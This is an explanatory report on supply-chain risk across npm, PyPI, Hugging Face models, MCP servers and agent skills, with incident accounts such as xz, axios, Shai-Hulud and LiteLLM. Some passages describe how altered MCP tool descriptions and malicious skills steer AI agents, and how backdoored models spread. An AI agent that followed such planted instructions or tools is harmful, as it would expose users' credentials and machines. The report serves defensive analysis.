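# Small-maintainer risk in open AI model hubs and agent tool registries

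## How packages, models and agent tools are published and installed

A software registry is a public service where people publish software packages that others install by name. npm is the main registry for JavaScript, and PyPI, the Python Package Index, is the main one for Python. A typical application uses many packages written by strangers, some of them maintained by only one or two people. Attackers have repeatedly reached large numbers of users through such packages by stealing a publisher's account, choosing a name that resembles a popular one, or taking over a project that its owner had abandoned.

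AI developers now share their work in much the same way. Hugging Face is a "model hub", a registry for AI models and datasets. Other registries list tools for AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task by running commands and calling other software. Almost anyone can publish on these registries and few people review what appears, so they may share the weaknesses of package registries. How far they do depends on how publishing and installing work, which varies by kind of registry.

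A maintainer is a person or account with the right to publish new versions under a name. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019), a study of npm, similarly defines a package's maintainers as all the users who hold publishing rights for it. Under this definition, maintainers can include someone who has not touched the code for years and exclude someone who wrote most of it.

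### A package, from upload to running code

To share a package on npm, a developer creates an account, which is free for public packages, and runs `npm publish` in the folder that holds the code. npm makes her the package's first maintainer, and she can add others. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that the process doesn't require a link to a public code repository, such as one on GitHub. The published files can therefore differ from the code that outsiders read there, and an attacker who controls the npm account can release a new version without leaving a trace in the repository.

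PyPI works similarly. It rejects disposable email addresses at registration and rejects uploads that break certain format rules, but neither check covers what the code does.

Once the package is public, its existing versions can't change. Under npm's unpublish policy, nobody can use the same name and version number together again, even after the maintainer has withdrawn the original. A maintainer can remove a new package within the first 72 hours if no other package on npm depends on it. After that, the package must also have a single owner and fewer than 300 downloads in the past week.

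PyPI's rules have been looser. Its individual files never change, but a release is a set of files, often with separate builds for different versions of Python, and until July 2026 a maintainer could add a file to a release that was years old. Anyone with a stolen publishing credential could have added a malicious file to a version that users had long trusted. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) describes the rule that ended this. PyPI knew of no attack that had used this method, and the rule seemed likely to disrupt few projects, since only 56 of the 15,000 most popular packages had added a build for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after the release came out.

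Fixed versions protect users who request an exact version, but many projects specify a range. In npm, the entry `^1.4.0` accepts any version from 1.4.0 up to, but not including, 2.0.0, and npm selects a version from that range during installation. Suppose a shop's website uses a calendar package, which uses the date package with that range. When the date package's maintainer publishes 1.4.1, the next fresh installation of the website fetches it, even though neither the shop nor the calendar package's maintainers chose to update. The date package is a transitive dependency of the website, meaning it is installed because another package needs it. These dependencies accumulate quickly. Zimmermann and colleagues counted 47 for Express.js, a popular JavaScript web framework, compared with ten for the core of Spring, a comparable Java framework.

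A lock file interrupts this flow by recording the exact version of every package in the dependency tree. Later installations use those same versions until someone regenerates the file, so the lock file also delays security fixes.

Code from an npm package can run during installation, because the package may include install scripts. In July 2018 an attacker used such a script in the popular package eslint-scope to try to send users' local files to a remote server. GitHub, which owns npm, explains that attackers like install scripts because they can collect passwords and tokens immediately, without waiting for someone to run the program. GitHub changed npm's default in July 2026. According to its *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), version 12 of the npm installer no longer runs dependencies' install scripts unless the developer has allowed them, and it refuses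 dependencies that come from Git repositories or arbitrary web addresses. Developers can list the blocked scripts and approve or deny them package by package (GitHub, *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12*, 2026). Installing a Python package from source may also run the package's own build code on the user's machine.

A package's code also runs when the application loads it, and npm's new default does not change that. JavaScript does not give code from different packages separate privileges. In Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, a date-formatting package can by default read the same files and open the same network connections as the application that loads it.

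### A model on Hugging Face

A model on Hugging Face has a two-part name, account and model, such as `lysandre/arxiv-nlp`. Its files are stored in a Git repository, where every saved change (a "commit") has its own identifying hash. They include the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), configuration files and sometimes program code. Hugging Face automatically scans uploads for malware but does not review models before they appear.

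To use the model, a programmer writes its name into a program, and a library downloads the files. By default, the library downloads the latest version on the repository's main branch, as Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub* explains. To get a particular version, the programmer has to set the optional `revision` parameter to a branch, a tag or a commit hash. Only a commit hash guarantees the same content every time, because the owner can move branches and tags.

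This default is looser than npm's. A version range has an upper bound, and npm automatically writes a lock file, while a bare model name refers to whatever the account most recently uploaded. But the library stores each download in a folder named after its commit hash, so users can check later which version they downloaded.

Models are less exposed than packages to changes upstream. Many models on the hub are derivatives, and the Qwen family is the most common base, according to news.baeke.info's *Open-source AI ecosystem in 2026* (2026). A fully retrained derivative contains its own altered copy of the base weights, so a later change to the base does not reach it the way a new package version reaches an application. Adapters are the exception, because they are small add-on files that a program combines with the base model at loading time. Weights are only numbers and have no privileges of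 their own, but some model file formats can carry code that runs when a program opens them.

### MCP servers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting AI applications to outside tools. An MCP server is a program that offers such tools, for instance a tool that searches a database or files a bug report. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) describes how a user adds a server to a host, which is an application such as the code editor Cursor or Claude Desktop. The user edits a settings file, which holds a command that starts a program on the user's own computer if the server is local, or little more than a web address if it is remote.

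The host then requests the server's list of tools and passes their names and descriptions to the language model with the user's request. The model selects a tool and fills in its inputs, and the host makes the call and returns the result to the model. Hosts ask the user to confirm each call by default, though all four that Li and Gao examined can also run tools without asking. Descriptions matter far more in MCP than on npm, where they help people search, because the model chooses its actions partly based on them. Rewording a description can therefore be enough to change what an agent does.

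An entry in the official MCP registry is mostly a pointer to a package or a remote address. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected every entry in August 2026 and found that 73.1% of version records named a package to install and 35.9% gave a remote address. None contained the tool descriptions, because the registry's format has no place for them. A server installed from npm is therefore subject to npm's rules and risks. A server at a remote address has no fixed version from the user's side, because its operator can rewrite the tools at any time. The host applications that Li and Gao studied fetch the new descriptions when the user restarts the application, changes the settings file or switches the server off and on.

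### Agent skills

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions that an agent loads to learn a task. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and several dozen agent products have since adopted it (Li, Wu and colleagues, *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, 2026). The only required file is SKILL.md, which opens with a name and a short description, followed by instructions to the agent in ordinary prose. The paper's sample skill for PDF files includes an instruction to run an accompanying script, `extract.py`, whenever the user wants to extract text from a PDF.

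Agents load skills in stages. At start-up, the agent reads the name and description of every installed skill. If a request seems to match a description, the agent opens that skill's full SKILL.md, and it reads further files or runs scripts when the instructions call for them. The model receives only a script's output, never its source code.

A user approves a skill once, and the approval covers later sessions. The approval is tied to the skill's identity rather than to a particular version of its text, so it still applies after the author edits an installed skill. The access a skill gets depends on the product. The same skill runs in an isolated environment on Anthropic's Claude API, but in the coding tool Claude Code it runs with the user's full local privileges unless the user turns on isolation. Authors can list the tools a skill is supposed to need, but only Claude Code applies that list,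 while Anthropic's Agent SDK ignores it.

A developer can publish a skill simply by putting its folder in a public GitHub repository. As of January 2026, no AI agent vendor kept an official central registry, according to *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The two largest community directories built their listings mainly by crawling GitHub, without vetting what they found. By contrast, ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI offered from 2023 to April 2024, went through automated and human review and ran on the provider's servers. They attracted few developers and users, which Li and colleagues attribute to the programming they required and the narrow range of things they could do.

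### The four compared

| | Package (npm, PyPI) | Model (Hugging Face) | MCP server | Agent skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may publish | Anyone with a free account | Anyone with a free account | Anyone | Anyone with a public GitHub repository |
| Checks before users can install | Account and format checks | Automated malware scans, no prior review | Few; malware review and signing largely absent | No mandatory review in the major marketplaces |
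| Are versions immutable? | Yes, though PyPI releases accept new files for 14 days | Commits are; branches and tags can move | Packages follow their own registry's rules; remote servers can change at any time | No general guarantee |
| Do updates arrive automatically? | Within the version range, unless a lock file prevents it | Yes, unless the user names a commit | Remote: yes. Local: depends on the launch command | No common rule; edits keep the original approval |
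| What can it do once loaded? | Whatever the application can do | Shape the model's output; some formats can run code | Influence the model through descriptions; local servers also run code on the user's machine | Instruct the agent and run scripts, often with the user's full privileges |

### Sizes, and the long tail

npm held 4,334,379 entries on 27 August 2026 by the count in *The npm supply chain in 2026* (2026), an upper bound because it includes placeholders and withdrawn packages. For comparison, *Original Sin of npm* (2026) gives 3,946,361 packages for September 2023. PyPI's own counter stood at 941,507 projects in late November 2026, after a year, 2025, in which PyPI (2025) recorded more than 130,000 new ones. Hugging Face (2026) reported over 2 million public models and 500,000 public datasets for 2025, and its later analysis, covering January to August 2026, put the models at 2.96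 million.

The registries for agent tools are smaller and much younger. Kraishan found 21,643 servers in the official MCP registry in August 2026, with the oldest record dating from September 2025. Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from the two community directories in January 2026, three months after the format appeared. Those skills came from only 11,246 repositories, nearly nine per repository, so the skill count overstates the number of people involved.

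Most of these millions of items belong to the long tail, where each item has few users and usually one maintainer. The long tail is a security problem mainly because important systems depend on some of these items. npm lets a single owner withdraw an obscure package that nothing depends on, because little would break. But an obscure package can still be important. When the small utility left-pad disappeared from npm in March 2016, a large share of all npm packages became unavailable because they relied on it directly or through other packages.

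### Four routes to harm

An attacker can always publish something malicious under a new name. Liu and colleagues show a skill called math-calculator whose script secretly gave an outsider control of the user's machine. But a new item has no users, so the attacker has to attract them. Four other routes exploit existing trust, and they need different defences. A stronger login, for example, does not stop an attacker from publishing under a look-alike name.

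**Taking over** means gaining the publishing rights to an existing item, either by stealing a maintainer's credentials or by persuading the maintainer to share those rights. An attacker persuaded the maintainer of the npm package event-stream to grant publishing rights, then removed that maintainer. After a takeover, the attacker's next release can reach every user whose version range accepts it.

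**Imitating** means publishing under a name that people mistake for a known one, such as `github-mcp` beside `github`. It affects only those who choose the imitation by mistake. With skills, the agent may make that choice, based on a description that the attacker wrote.

**Inheriting** means registering an account or project name that its earlier owner gave up, so that old references lead to the new owner. Directories that only link to GitHub are vulnerable to this unless they keep checking who owns the linked pages.

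**Changing** means the publisher alters what an item does after people have come to rely on it, without needing a new owner or name. For example, the operator of a remote MCP server can do this without releasing a new version.

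## How much software depends on a few maintainers

When an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the damage depends largely on how many other packages install that maintainer's code. Zimmermann and colleagues developed a way to count these packages, and most later studies of package registries use a similar idea.

### Reach and trust

The method starts from a graph in which every package is a point, and an arrow runs from each package to every package it lists as a dependency. Four sets follow from the graph:

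- **Package reach**, PR(p), contains every package that depends on package p, directly or through other packages.
- **Implicitly trusted packages**, ITP(p), contains every package that p depends on, directly or through other packages.
- **Maintainer reach**, MR(m), combines the sets PR(p) for every package p that maintainer m can publish.
- **Implicitly trusted maintainers**, ITM(p), contains everyone who can publish at least one package in ITP(p).

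Suppose a tiny registry holds six packages, kept by four people:

| Package | Direct dependencies | Maintainer | Package reach | Implicitly trusted packages | Implicitly trusted maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| date | none | Ana | 2 (calendar, booking) | 0 | 0 |
| pad | none | Ana | 3 (table, booking, report) | 0 | 0 |
| calendar | date | Ben | 1 (booking) | 1 (date) | 1 (Ana) |
| table | pad | Chloe | 2 (booking, report) | 1 (pad) | 1 (Ana) |
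| booking | calendar, table | Dev | 0 | 4 (calendar, date, table, pad) | 3 (Ana, Ben, Chloe) |
| report | table | Dev | 0 | 2 (table, pad) | 2 (Ana, Chloe) |

Ana's maintainer reach is four, because calendar, booking, table and report depend on her two packages. Booking depends on both but counts only once. Chloe's reach is two, Ben's is one and Dev's is zero. The definition leaves out a maintainer's own packages unless they depend on each other, so it slightly understates the danger. Someone with Ana's password could get malicious code into her own two packages as well as the other four.

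The package reach and trusted packages columns both add up to eight, because each pair of connected packages is counted once in each column. Their averages are therefore always equal. The largest values show whether one package reaches everything or many packages each reach a few others, which the average can't show.

### npm in 2018

Zimmermann and colleagues studied npm as it stood in April 2018, when it had 676,539 packages and 199,327 maintainers. The average package listed 2.8 direct dependencies, but installing it meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. The five packages with the most dependents each had between 134,774 and 166,086 of them, and the higher figure is about a quarter of the registry.

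Maintainer reach was similarly uneven. Each of 391 maintainers could reach more than 10,000 packages, up from 59 maintainers in 2015, and 20 maintainers together could reach more than half of npm. The researchers chose those 20 by starting with the maintainer who had the greatest reach, then repeatedly adding whoever brought in the most new packages. This method does not always find the smallest possible group, so fewer than 20 might be enough.

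Attackers can also succeed with smaller targets. In one of npm's best-known attacks, the target was event-stream, a package that 5,466 others depended on, directly or indirectly. There were 1,165 packages with at least as many dependents.

These figures count every package equally, however often it is installed, so half of npm's packages may account for much more or much less than half of its installations. A version range or lock file can also keep a malicious release from reaching some of the counted packages. Several people can share one account, as Microsoft developers probably do with `types`, which publishes most of npm's type definitions for TypeScript. The paper's average package reach of about 230 is also inconsistent with its other figures. On a single graph, that average must equal the average number of trusted packages, which the paper puts at about 80.

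The average npm package had 1.35 maintainers over its lifetime, while the 5,000 most popular averaged 2.83. Adding a second maintainer makes abandonment less likely, but it also creates another account for an attacker to steal. The 10,000 most popular packages each relied on about 20 outside maintainers on average, half the figure for npm as a whole, but 643 of them relied on more than 100.

### Newer counts for npm

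*Pinning Is Futile* (2025) measures a package's impact as the share of all npm downloads that would be affected if an attacker compromised it, including downloads of everything that depends on it. It uses npm data from September 2023, covering 1,566,434 packages and 7,873,239 dependencies. The 1,000 packages with the highest impact averaged 1.93%. At npm's 2024 volume of about 12 billion downloads a day, an attack on an average package in this group could affect roughly 230 million downloads a day. This is close to a worst case because the calculation assumes that every dependent package accepts new versions automatically.

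In the same study's sample of 10,000 popular and actively maintained npm packages, the mean number of transitive dependencies was 66 but the median was 11, because a few packages with very large dependency trees pull up the mean. The 2018 average of 79 is probably skewed in the same way. Finished applications tend to have more dependencies. The median GitHub project in the study had 11 direct and 150 transitive dependencies in the software it shipped, and 848 transitive dependencies once development tools were included. The study counted packages rather than maintainer accounts, so it doesn't show whether the figure of 39 maintainers has risen.

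### The odds for one installation

A small risk per account adds up across many accounts. Suppose that each of 39 maintainers has a 0.1% chance per year of losing control of their account, and that these events are independent. The 0.1% is an illustration, not a measured rate. The chance that an attacker gets at least one of the 39 accounts in a year is then 1 − 0.999³⁹, or about 3.8%. For a package that relies on 100 maintainers, the chance is about 9.5%.

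The account compromises are not really independent, because one phishing campaign or leak of reused passwords can catch several maintainers at once, and a breach of npm itself could expose every account. Even so, the 3.8% is at most slightly too low. If each account's risk stays at 0.1%, the chance of losing at least one is at most 39 × 0.1%, or 3.9%, and it would be just 0.1% if all 39 accounts were always compromised together. Linked compromises do more damage, though, because they hit many packages at the same time.

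Assuming equal risk is the more dangerous mistake, because attackers choose their targets, and an account that reaches 10,000 packages is worth far more effort than one that reaches ten. If one of the 39 accounts has a 5% yearly risk and the others stay at 0.1%, the chance that at least one is compromised in a year rises to 8.5%.

Companies also can't assume that the risks to their projects are independent. Two applications that share a dependency both rely on its maintainers, so one stolen account can affect both. To cause harm, the attacker still has to publish a release that users install before someone removes it.

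### Python's 730 packages

A study of PyPI found even stronger concentration, though it measured the effects of neglect rather than attack. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner, 2026) analysed 718,750 packages and 2,070,814 dependencies, using data collected in February 2026. Each package had a maintenance score from 0 to 10, based on recent activity in its code repository. The model multiplies a change in that score by the number of packages affected, which is the package's reach plus one for the package itself.

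In the six-package registry, the package pad reaches three others, so a change to it affects four packages. If pad's score is 3, raising it to 10 has an impact of 7 × 4 = 28, and letting it fall to 0 has an impact of −3 × 4 = −12. The researchers made both calculations for every package on PyPI and ranked the results. They found that 730 packages, or 0.10% of the total, accounted for 80% of the possible improvement and 82% of the possible decline.

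These percentages don't directly measure security risk. A widely used package that already scores 10 adds nothing to the improvement figure, even though it would be an excellent target for an attacker. The decline figure comes closer to measuring what an attack could do, because it gives weight to currently healthy packages with many dependents, but it still doesn't account for how many people use each package.

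Of the 730 packages, 311 (42.6%) had a single maintainer. Tsakpinis and colleagues counted one maintainer for a repository under a personal account, and as many maintainers as the organisation had members for a repository under an organisation. This method may undercount maintainers, because a personal repository may have several people with publishing rights on PyPI. It may also overcount them, because a package that belongs to a large organisation may depend on one employee. The 42.6% is therefore a rough sign that individuals look after a large part of Python's most important code.

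One advantage of this concentration is that defenders know which maintainers to vet first. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that vetting about 140 npm maintainers would halve the risk from compromised accounts.

### Model families

Developers usually build an AI model from an existing one, so models have family trees that look a lot like dependency graphs. They usually fine-tune the existing model (train it further on new data) or quantise it (store its weights less precisely so that it runs on a smaller computer). They can also merge several models or train an adapter. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced these relationships across 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One of IBM's Granite language models, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen derived directly from it, five by fine-tuning and 13 by quantisation,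 and only two of those 18 had descendants of their own.

A few model families dominate. Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, started with 2,975 models used by applications on Hugging Face and followed their fine-tuning links in both directions, reaching 109,211 models. Twenty-six root models had family trees more than 1,000 models wide, and 161 base models accounted for 90.1% of the dataset. Starting from models already in use probably favours large families, but both studies relied only on relationships that publishers had declared, so they missed some descendants.

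Taking over one of the 161 base models is less damaging than taking over one of npm's top packages, because most derivatives hold their own copy of the base weights. The damage therefore depends on when the attack happens.

If an attacker takes over the account behind a popular base model in June and uploads altered weights, a model fine-tuned from it in July may keep the attacker's changes. A model fine-tuned in May is unaffected, but an adapter trained in May may be exposed because it still relies on the base model's files. Copying also makes defense harder, because when the base model's owner fixes a problem, the fix does not reach existing copies.

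In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) tested how far problems spread through model families. They studied 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security scanner had flagged for threats such as hidden backdoors or malicious code that runs when a program loads the model. Only 136 of these (0.8%) had any declared fine-tuned descendants. They had 419 descendants in total, and the scanner had flagged 43 of those too. This is a minimum, because many descendants had not been scanned. In one family, the flagged parent used a file format that can run code when a program opens it, and only four of its 24 descendants had switched to safetensors, a format that cannot.

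Flagged models spread much further through ordinary programs. Nguyen and colleagues found 3,757 of them named in 5,040 GitHub repositories. Some of this use is testing, and the most frequently named model was one that Hugging Face publishes for automated tests. But a program that names a model without specifying a fixed version downloads whatever the account uploaded most recently, so the number of programs that load a model is a better measure of its owner's reach than the number of its descendants.

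Individual models seem to have modest reach so far. In the data from Ma and colleagues, 2,008 applications listed the models they used, and the most popular model appeared in 64 of them. More than two-thirds of the models appeared in only one application. The same applications had much deeper dependencies in their ordinary software, where nearly half of the library chains were seven steps deep, while most model families went no further than two generations. An AI application may therefore be more exposed to an unknown maintainer on PyPI than to the owner of a distant ancestor of its model.

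### Converters and quantisers

On model hubs, the publishers who quantise or convert other developers' models have influence similar to that of npm maintainers. Many people who run models on their own computers download these copies, made for a particular program, instead of the original files. They then have to trust whoever made the copy as well as the original developer, whatever precautions that developer takes.

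*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) used Hugging Face's complete download records from June 2020 to August 2025 to measure how much accounts that repackage models are used. One such account, lmstudio-community, converts models to run in the desktop program LM Studio. It received 16.4% of downloads of models created in the final year of that period. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose own models were among the year's most popular, received 9.6% of the same downloads. Two other accounts that repackage models for particular software, comfy and mlx-community, received 5.4% and 2.6%.

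Someone who stole an upload credential for lmstudio-community could replace copies of models from many different developers. These copies are hard to check because quantising changes the weights, so a user can't compare the file's hash with the original's and would have to repeat the conversion and compare the results. The download records don't show how many people can upload under the account's name.

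Some individuals have comparable influence. Bingsu, a user with no declared affiliation, received 5.3% of downloads over the whole period, against 6.5% for Google. (To exclude old software that keeps downloading models nobody uses, Longpre and colleagues counted only downloads within a year of a model's creation.)

Downloads on Hugging Face have become less concentrated, while on npm individual maintainers gained reach year after year. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together received 40% to 60% of Hugging Face downloads. Since then, developers outside the top 20 have increased their share from about 20% to more than half. Users now depend less on a few large companies, but more of what they download comes from accounts with no security team.

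### Skills and MCP servers

Agent skills have hardly any dependency chain of their own. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes installation as copying a folder to a place where the agent looks for it. No other skill is installed automatically. Users also add each MCP server themselves. Longer chains come from ordinary software packages. A server distributed as an npm package brings that package's dependencies with it, and a skill's scripts can use packages too.

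Publishing is also fairly spread out. Pandey and colleagues examined 6,309 skills from 2,392 publishers on two marketplaces. At least half of the publishers had only one skill in the sample, and the largest had 266, or about 4% of the total. They excluded the most popular skills and those nobody used, so the full marketplaces may look different. For MCP, Kraishan retrieved source code for 14,353 servers from 13,051 repositories, or about 1.1 servers per repository. One owner can have several repositories, but nothing in this data resembles the npm accounts that each publish more than 100 packages.

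Downloads are more concentrated than publishing. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, studied ClawHub, the public skill registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw. It held 65,175 skills in June 2026, nearly twice as many as three months earlier. The most popular 1% received 21.4% of all downloads and the top 10% received 46.9%, while the less popular half still received 18.8%. Skills in the top 1% had averaged about 20,000 downloads each since publication, whereas a major npm package can affect hundreds of millions of downloads a day through its dependents.

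The typical skill author therefore reaches few machines, but a compromised skill can do more harm on each one than most compromised packages can. A date-formatting package might run inside a web server with access to one database, while a skill directs an agent that may already be able to run commands, read the user's files and use the user's passwords. Installing the skill gives its author influence over how the agent uses these abilities. Kraishan makes a similar point about MCP servers, whose code runs with the user's credentials and access to the user's files and network.

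Pandey and colleagues found evidence that half of the skills could run shell commands and 13% could access credentials. On ClawHub, Xiong and Zhang found signs of shell commands in 58% of the skills whose text they could read. These figures come from examining the skills' contents, so they show what a skill might do, not what it does in practice. Most of these abilities also have legitimate uses, since a skill that deploys a website, for example, has to run commands.

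These tools get little reliable checking. On ClawHub, 77.9% of skills had no user stars or comments, and the registry's three automated scanners disagreed about more than a third of the skills they had all examined. Popularity is also a weak guide to security. Among MCP servers, Kraishan found that projects with about 2.7 times as many GitHub stars had only 22% lower odds of a serious security warning, after accounting for factors such as the project's age and the amount of code. A company that ranks its dependencies only by how widely they are used would put nearly all of these tools at the bottom of the list, including those that can read its developers' passwords.

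## Stolen accounts and transferred publishing rights

Some attackers take over packages by stealing a maintainer's credentials through phishing, a leaked token or an expired email domain. Others offer to help an overworked maintainer and are given publishing rights. In both cases, users still see the same name and download page.

### Maintainers who handed over control

In 2018 the npm package event-stream had about two million downloads a week, but its author, Dominic Tarr, had stopped using it and earned nothing from it. A stranger with the username right9ctrl emailed him offering to maintain it, and Tarr agreed. In September right9ctrl released a version with a new dependency, flatmap-stream, which was harmless at first. An October release of flatmap-stream carried code aimed at Copay, a bitcoin wallet from the company BitPay that depended on event-stream. The code did nothing in other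 programs, which helped it stay hidden. A developer publicly questioned the code on 20 November, and npm removed it six days later, about seven weeks after the malicious release. BitPay told users of the affected Copay versions to treat their private keys as stolen.

The xz backdoor of 2024 took far more preparation. xz is a file-compression tool whose library, liblzma, is part of most Linux systems. Lasse Collin had maintained it largely alone. A contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending patches in 2021. During 2022, several accounts with little other history complained on the project's mailing list that updates were too slow and urged Collin to bring in another maintainer. These accounts were probably part of the same operation as Jia Tan. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited his work and that xz was an unpaid hobby project. Jia Tan gradually became a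 co-maintainer and was publishing releases by 2023.

In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version of liblzma with a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on a server through its remote login service. One step of the attack existed only in the release archives, so people who read the public repository could not see it. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to liblzma and published his findings on 29 March, five weeks after the release. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of Debian, Fedora and other Linux distributions, but few production servers.

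Stronger logins would not have stopped either attack, because both attackers had legitimate publishing rights. The maintainers are hard to blame. Both were volunteers with more work than they could do, and refusing all outside help would have left their users with nobody to fix bugs.

### Two accounts stolen by deception

Attackers can gain publishing rights quickly by stealing a maintainer's account. On 8 September 2025 Josh Junon, known online as Qix, answered an email that asked him to update his two-factor login. It came from support@npmjs.help, an address that did not belong to npm. Snyk's *npm Supply Chain Attack via Open Source maintainer compromise* (2025) describes how the attacker took over his npm account and gained the right to publish the same packages he could. These included chalk and debug, small utilities that many JavaScript projects install indirectly. The 18 packages first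 found to be affected together had more than two billion downloads a week.

The malicious versions were available for about two hours. They contained code that ran in web pages and redirected cryptocurrency payments to the attacker. Someone could lose money only by making such a payment on a website that had been rebuilt with a malicious version during that time. Blockchain analysts traced roughly $1,000 or less to the attacker.

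The theft of axios, a library that JavaScript programs use to send web requests, involved a more elaborate deception. According to the lead maintainer's account, quoted in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026), the attacker gained access to the maintainer's computer by impersonating a real contact, setting up a fake Slack workspace and arranging a Microsoft Teams meeting. Someone who controls a computer can often use its owner's open sessions, so a second login factor gives limited protection.

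*Axios compromised* (Meenakshi S L and Raj, 2026) reports that the attacker published axios 1.14.1 and 0.30.4 within 39 minutes of each other on 31 March 2026. The first continued the current version line and the second an older one, so version ranges in either line would accept the update. Both added a new dependency whose install script downloaded a program for controlling the machine remotely. The two versions were available from 00:21 to 03:25 UTC, according to *Three hours on npm* (2026).

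Axios had more than 400 million downloads a month, and Datadog Security Labs (2026) counted 174,000 npm packages that depended on it. The attack also affected several components maintained by Datadog itself, a software monitoring company. Bugs in the Windows and Linux versions of the malware limited the harm, and the Linux version crashed inside containers, the isolated environments that many companies use to build and run software. Organisations also escaped if their lock files held axios at an earlier version or their build systems blocked install scripts, as SANS (2026), a security training institute, points out. The full number of victims is hard to establish because the malware replaced its own files with clean ones. UNU (2026) warns that anyone who inspects the installed package afterwards finds nothing wrong.

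### How a worm multiplies one theft

Unlike the Qix and axios attacks, which each used one account, a worm spreads from account to account on its own. When someone installs an infected package, the malware searches the machine for passwords and tokens. If it finds a token that can publish packages, it adds itself to those packages and releases new versions. When other maintainers install these versions, the process repeats.

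The six-package registry shows why maintainer reach understates the danger. Ben, who maintains calendar, has a reach of one. Suppose a worm gets into calendar through Ben's account. When Dev installs calendar to work on booking, the worm steals Dev's token, which can also publish report. The worm then uses the token to infect report, even though report doesn't depend on Ben's package, directly or indirectly.

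A worm's growth depends on how many others each infected maintainer infects on average. If the average is two, one stolen account leads to more than a thousand new infections in the tenth round. If the average is below one, the worm dies out. Defenders can therefore stop a worm without protecting every maintainer, as long as enough of them are hard to infect or hold no token the worm can use.

Shai-Hulud was the first worm to spread widely on npm. It appeared in mid-September 2025, a week after the Qix phishing, and investigators thought it had probably started with phishing too. GitHub removed more than 500 infected packages. The worm also copied the secrets it stole into public GitHub repositories, where other criminals could find them. A second wave in November reached about 800 packages. In December, weeks after the infected packages were gone, thieves published a malicious version of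 the browser extension for Trust Wallet, a cryptocurrency wallet, and its users lost about $8.5 million. Trust Wallet later said that the November wave had probably exposed the credentials the thieves used.

### keyv and flat-cache

Attackers kept reusing the worm's code in 2026. On 4 August, one used it on keyv and flat-cache, two packages for storing temporary data that many developer tools install. In the previous month, keyv had over 600 million downloads and flat-cache nearly 580 million, according to Elastic Security Labs (2026). The attacker had taken over the GitHub account of the packages' maintainer, Jared Wray. Nobody had established how by the time Chainguard published *The keyv and cacheable npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026).

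Datadog Security Labs' *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (2026) gives a timeline of the morning. The first malicious change entered keyv's repository at 09:02 UTC. At 09:08 someone, it is unclear who, used Wray's account to warn of unexpected code and ask that nobody publish until it had been investigated. The malicious keyv 6.0.0 went out anyway at 09:35, and ten more packages followed by 10:28. A public malware database listed the flat-cache release at 10:43, about half an hour after publication (OSV's *MAL-2026-11971* (2026)). At 11:16 npm still installed eight of the 11 malicious releases by default, according to Snyk's *Inside the keyv npm Compromise* (2026).

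keyv's huge download figure overstates how many projects were exposed. The previous release was 5.6.0, and a range such as `^5.6.0` does not accept version 6.0.0. The malicious flat-cache release was more dangerous in this respect, since it moved only from 6.1.23 to 6.1.24, although projects on older lines were safe from it too. npm 12, which blocks install scripts by default, had also come out a few weeks earlier, but many developers still used older installers.

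Chainguard reports that estimates of how many packages the worm affected ranged from roughly 400 to over 2,200. Some of these estimates probably counted package versions rather than packages. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* reports that the worm had affected more than 1,300 package versions and entered the software of several organisations.

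After npm had restored safe versions, keyv's source repository still contained the malware, so Wray could have unknowingly published it again. The worm had also added settings files to the repository that could run the worm when a developer opened the project in the editor VS Code or the AI coding tool Claude Code, if the developer had marked the project as trusted.

Experts disagreed about the usual first step, cancelling stolen tokens. Marinho (2026), in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet*, warned that cancelling a token armed the malware. Chainguard had found no confirmed destructive trigger in this version, but knew of such triggers in earlier ones. It advised checking the machine for remaining malware before replacing any credentials, which is sensible whether or not this version has such a trigger.

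### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is a Python library and gateway that gives programs a single interface to more than 100 language models. An application sends its request to LiteLLM, which adds the right access key, forwards the request to a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and returns the answer. A machine that runs LiteLLM therefore tends to hold keys for several AI providers, as well as ordinary cloud passwords. Users typically installed it 15 to 20 million times a week, according to PyPI (2026).

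The attackers got in through a security tool. LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy, a scanner from the company Aqua Security, to look for vulnerabilities, and a group called TeamPCP had already compromised Trivy. LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, name three weaknesses that together gave the group LiteLLM's publishing credentials:

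- The build system did not pin Trivy to a fixed version, so it ran the compromised one.
- Scanning and publishing shared one environment, so the scanner could read secrets that it had no need for.
- The publishing credentials were permanent, so they still worked after the theft.

The attackers used the stolen PyPI credential to bypass LiteLLM's release process. They uploaded version 1.82.7 directly at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 soon after. The code on GitHub stayed clean. The malware collected cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, then sent them to models.litellm.cloud, a domain LiteLLM did not own (LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026)). Version 1.82.8 also added a file that Python processes whenever it starts, so the malware could run in programs that never used LiteLLM.

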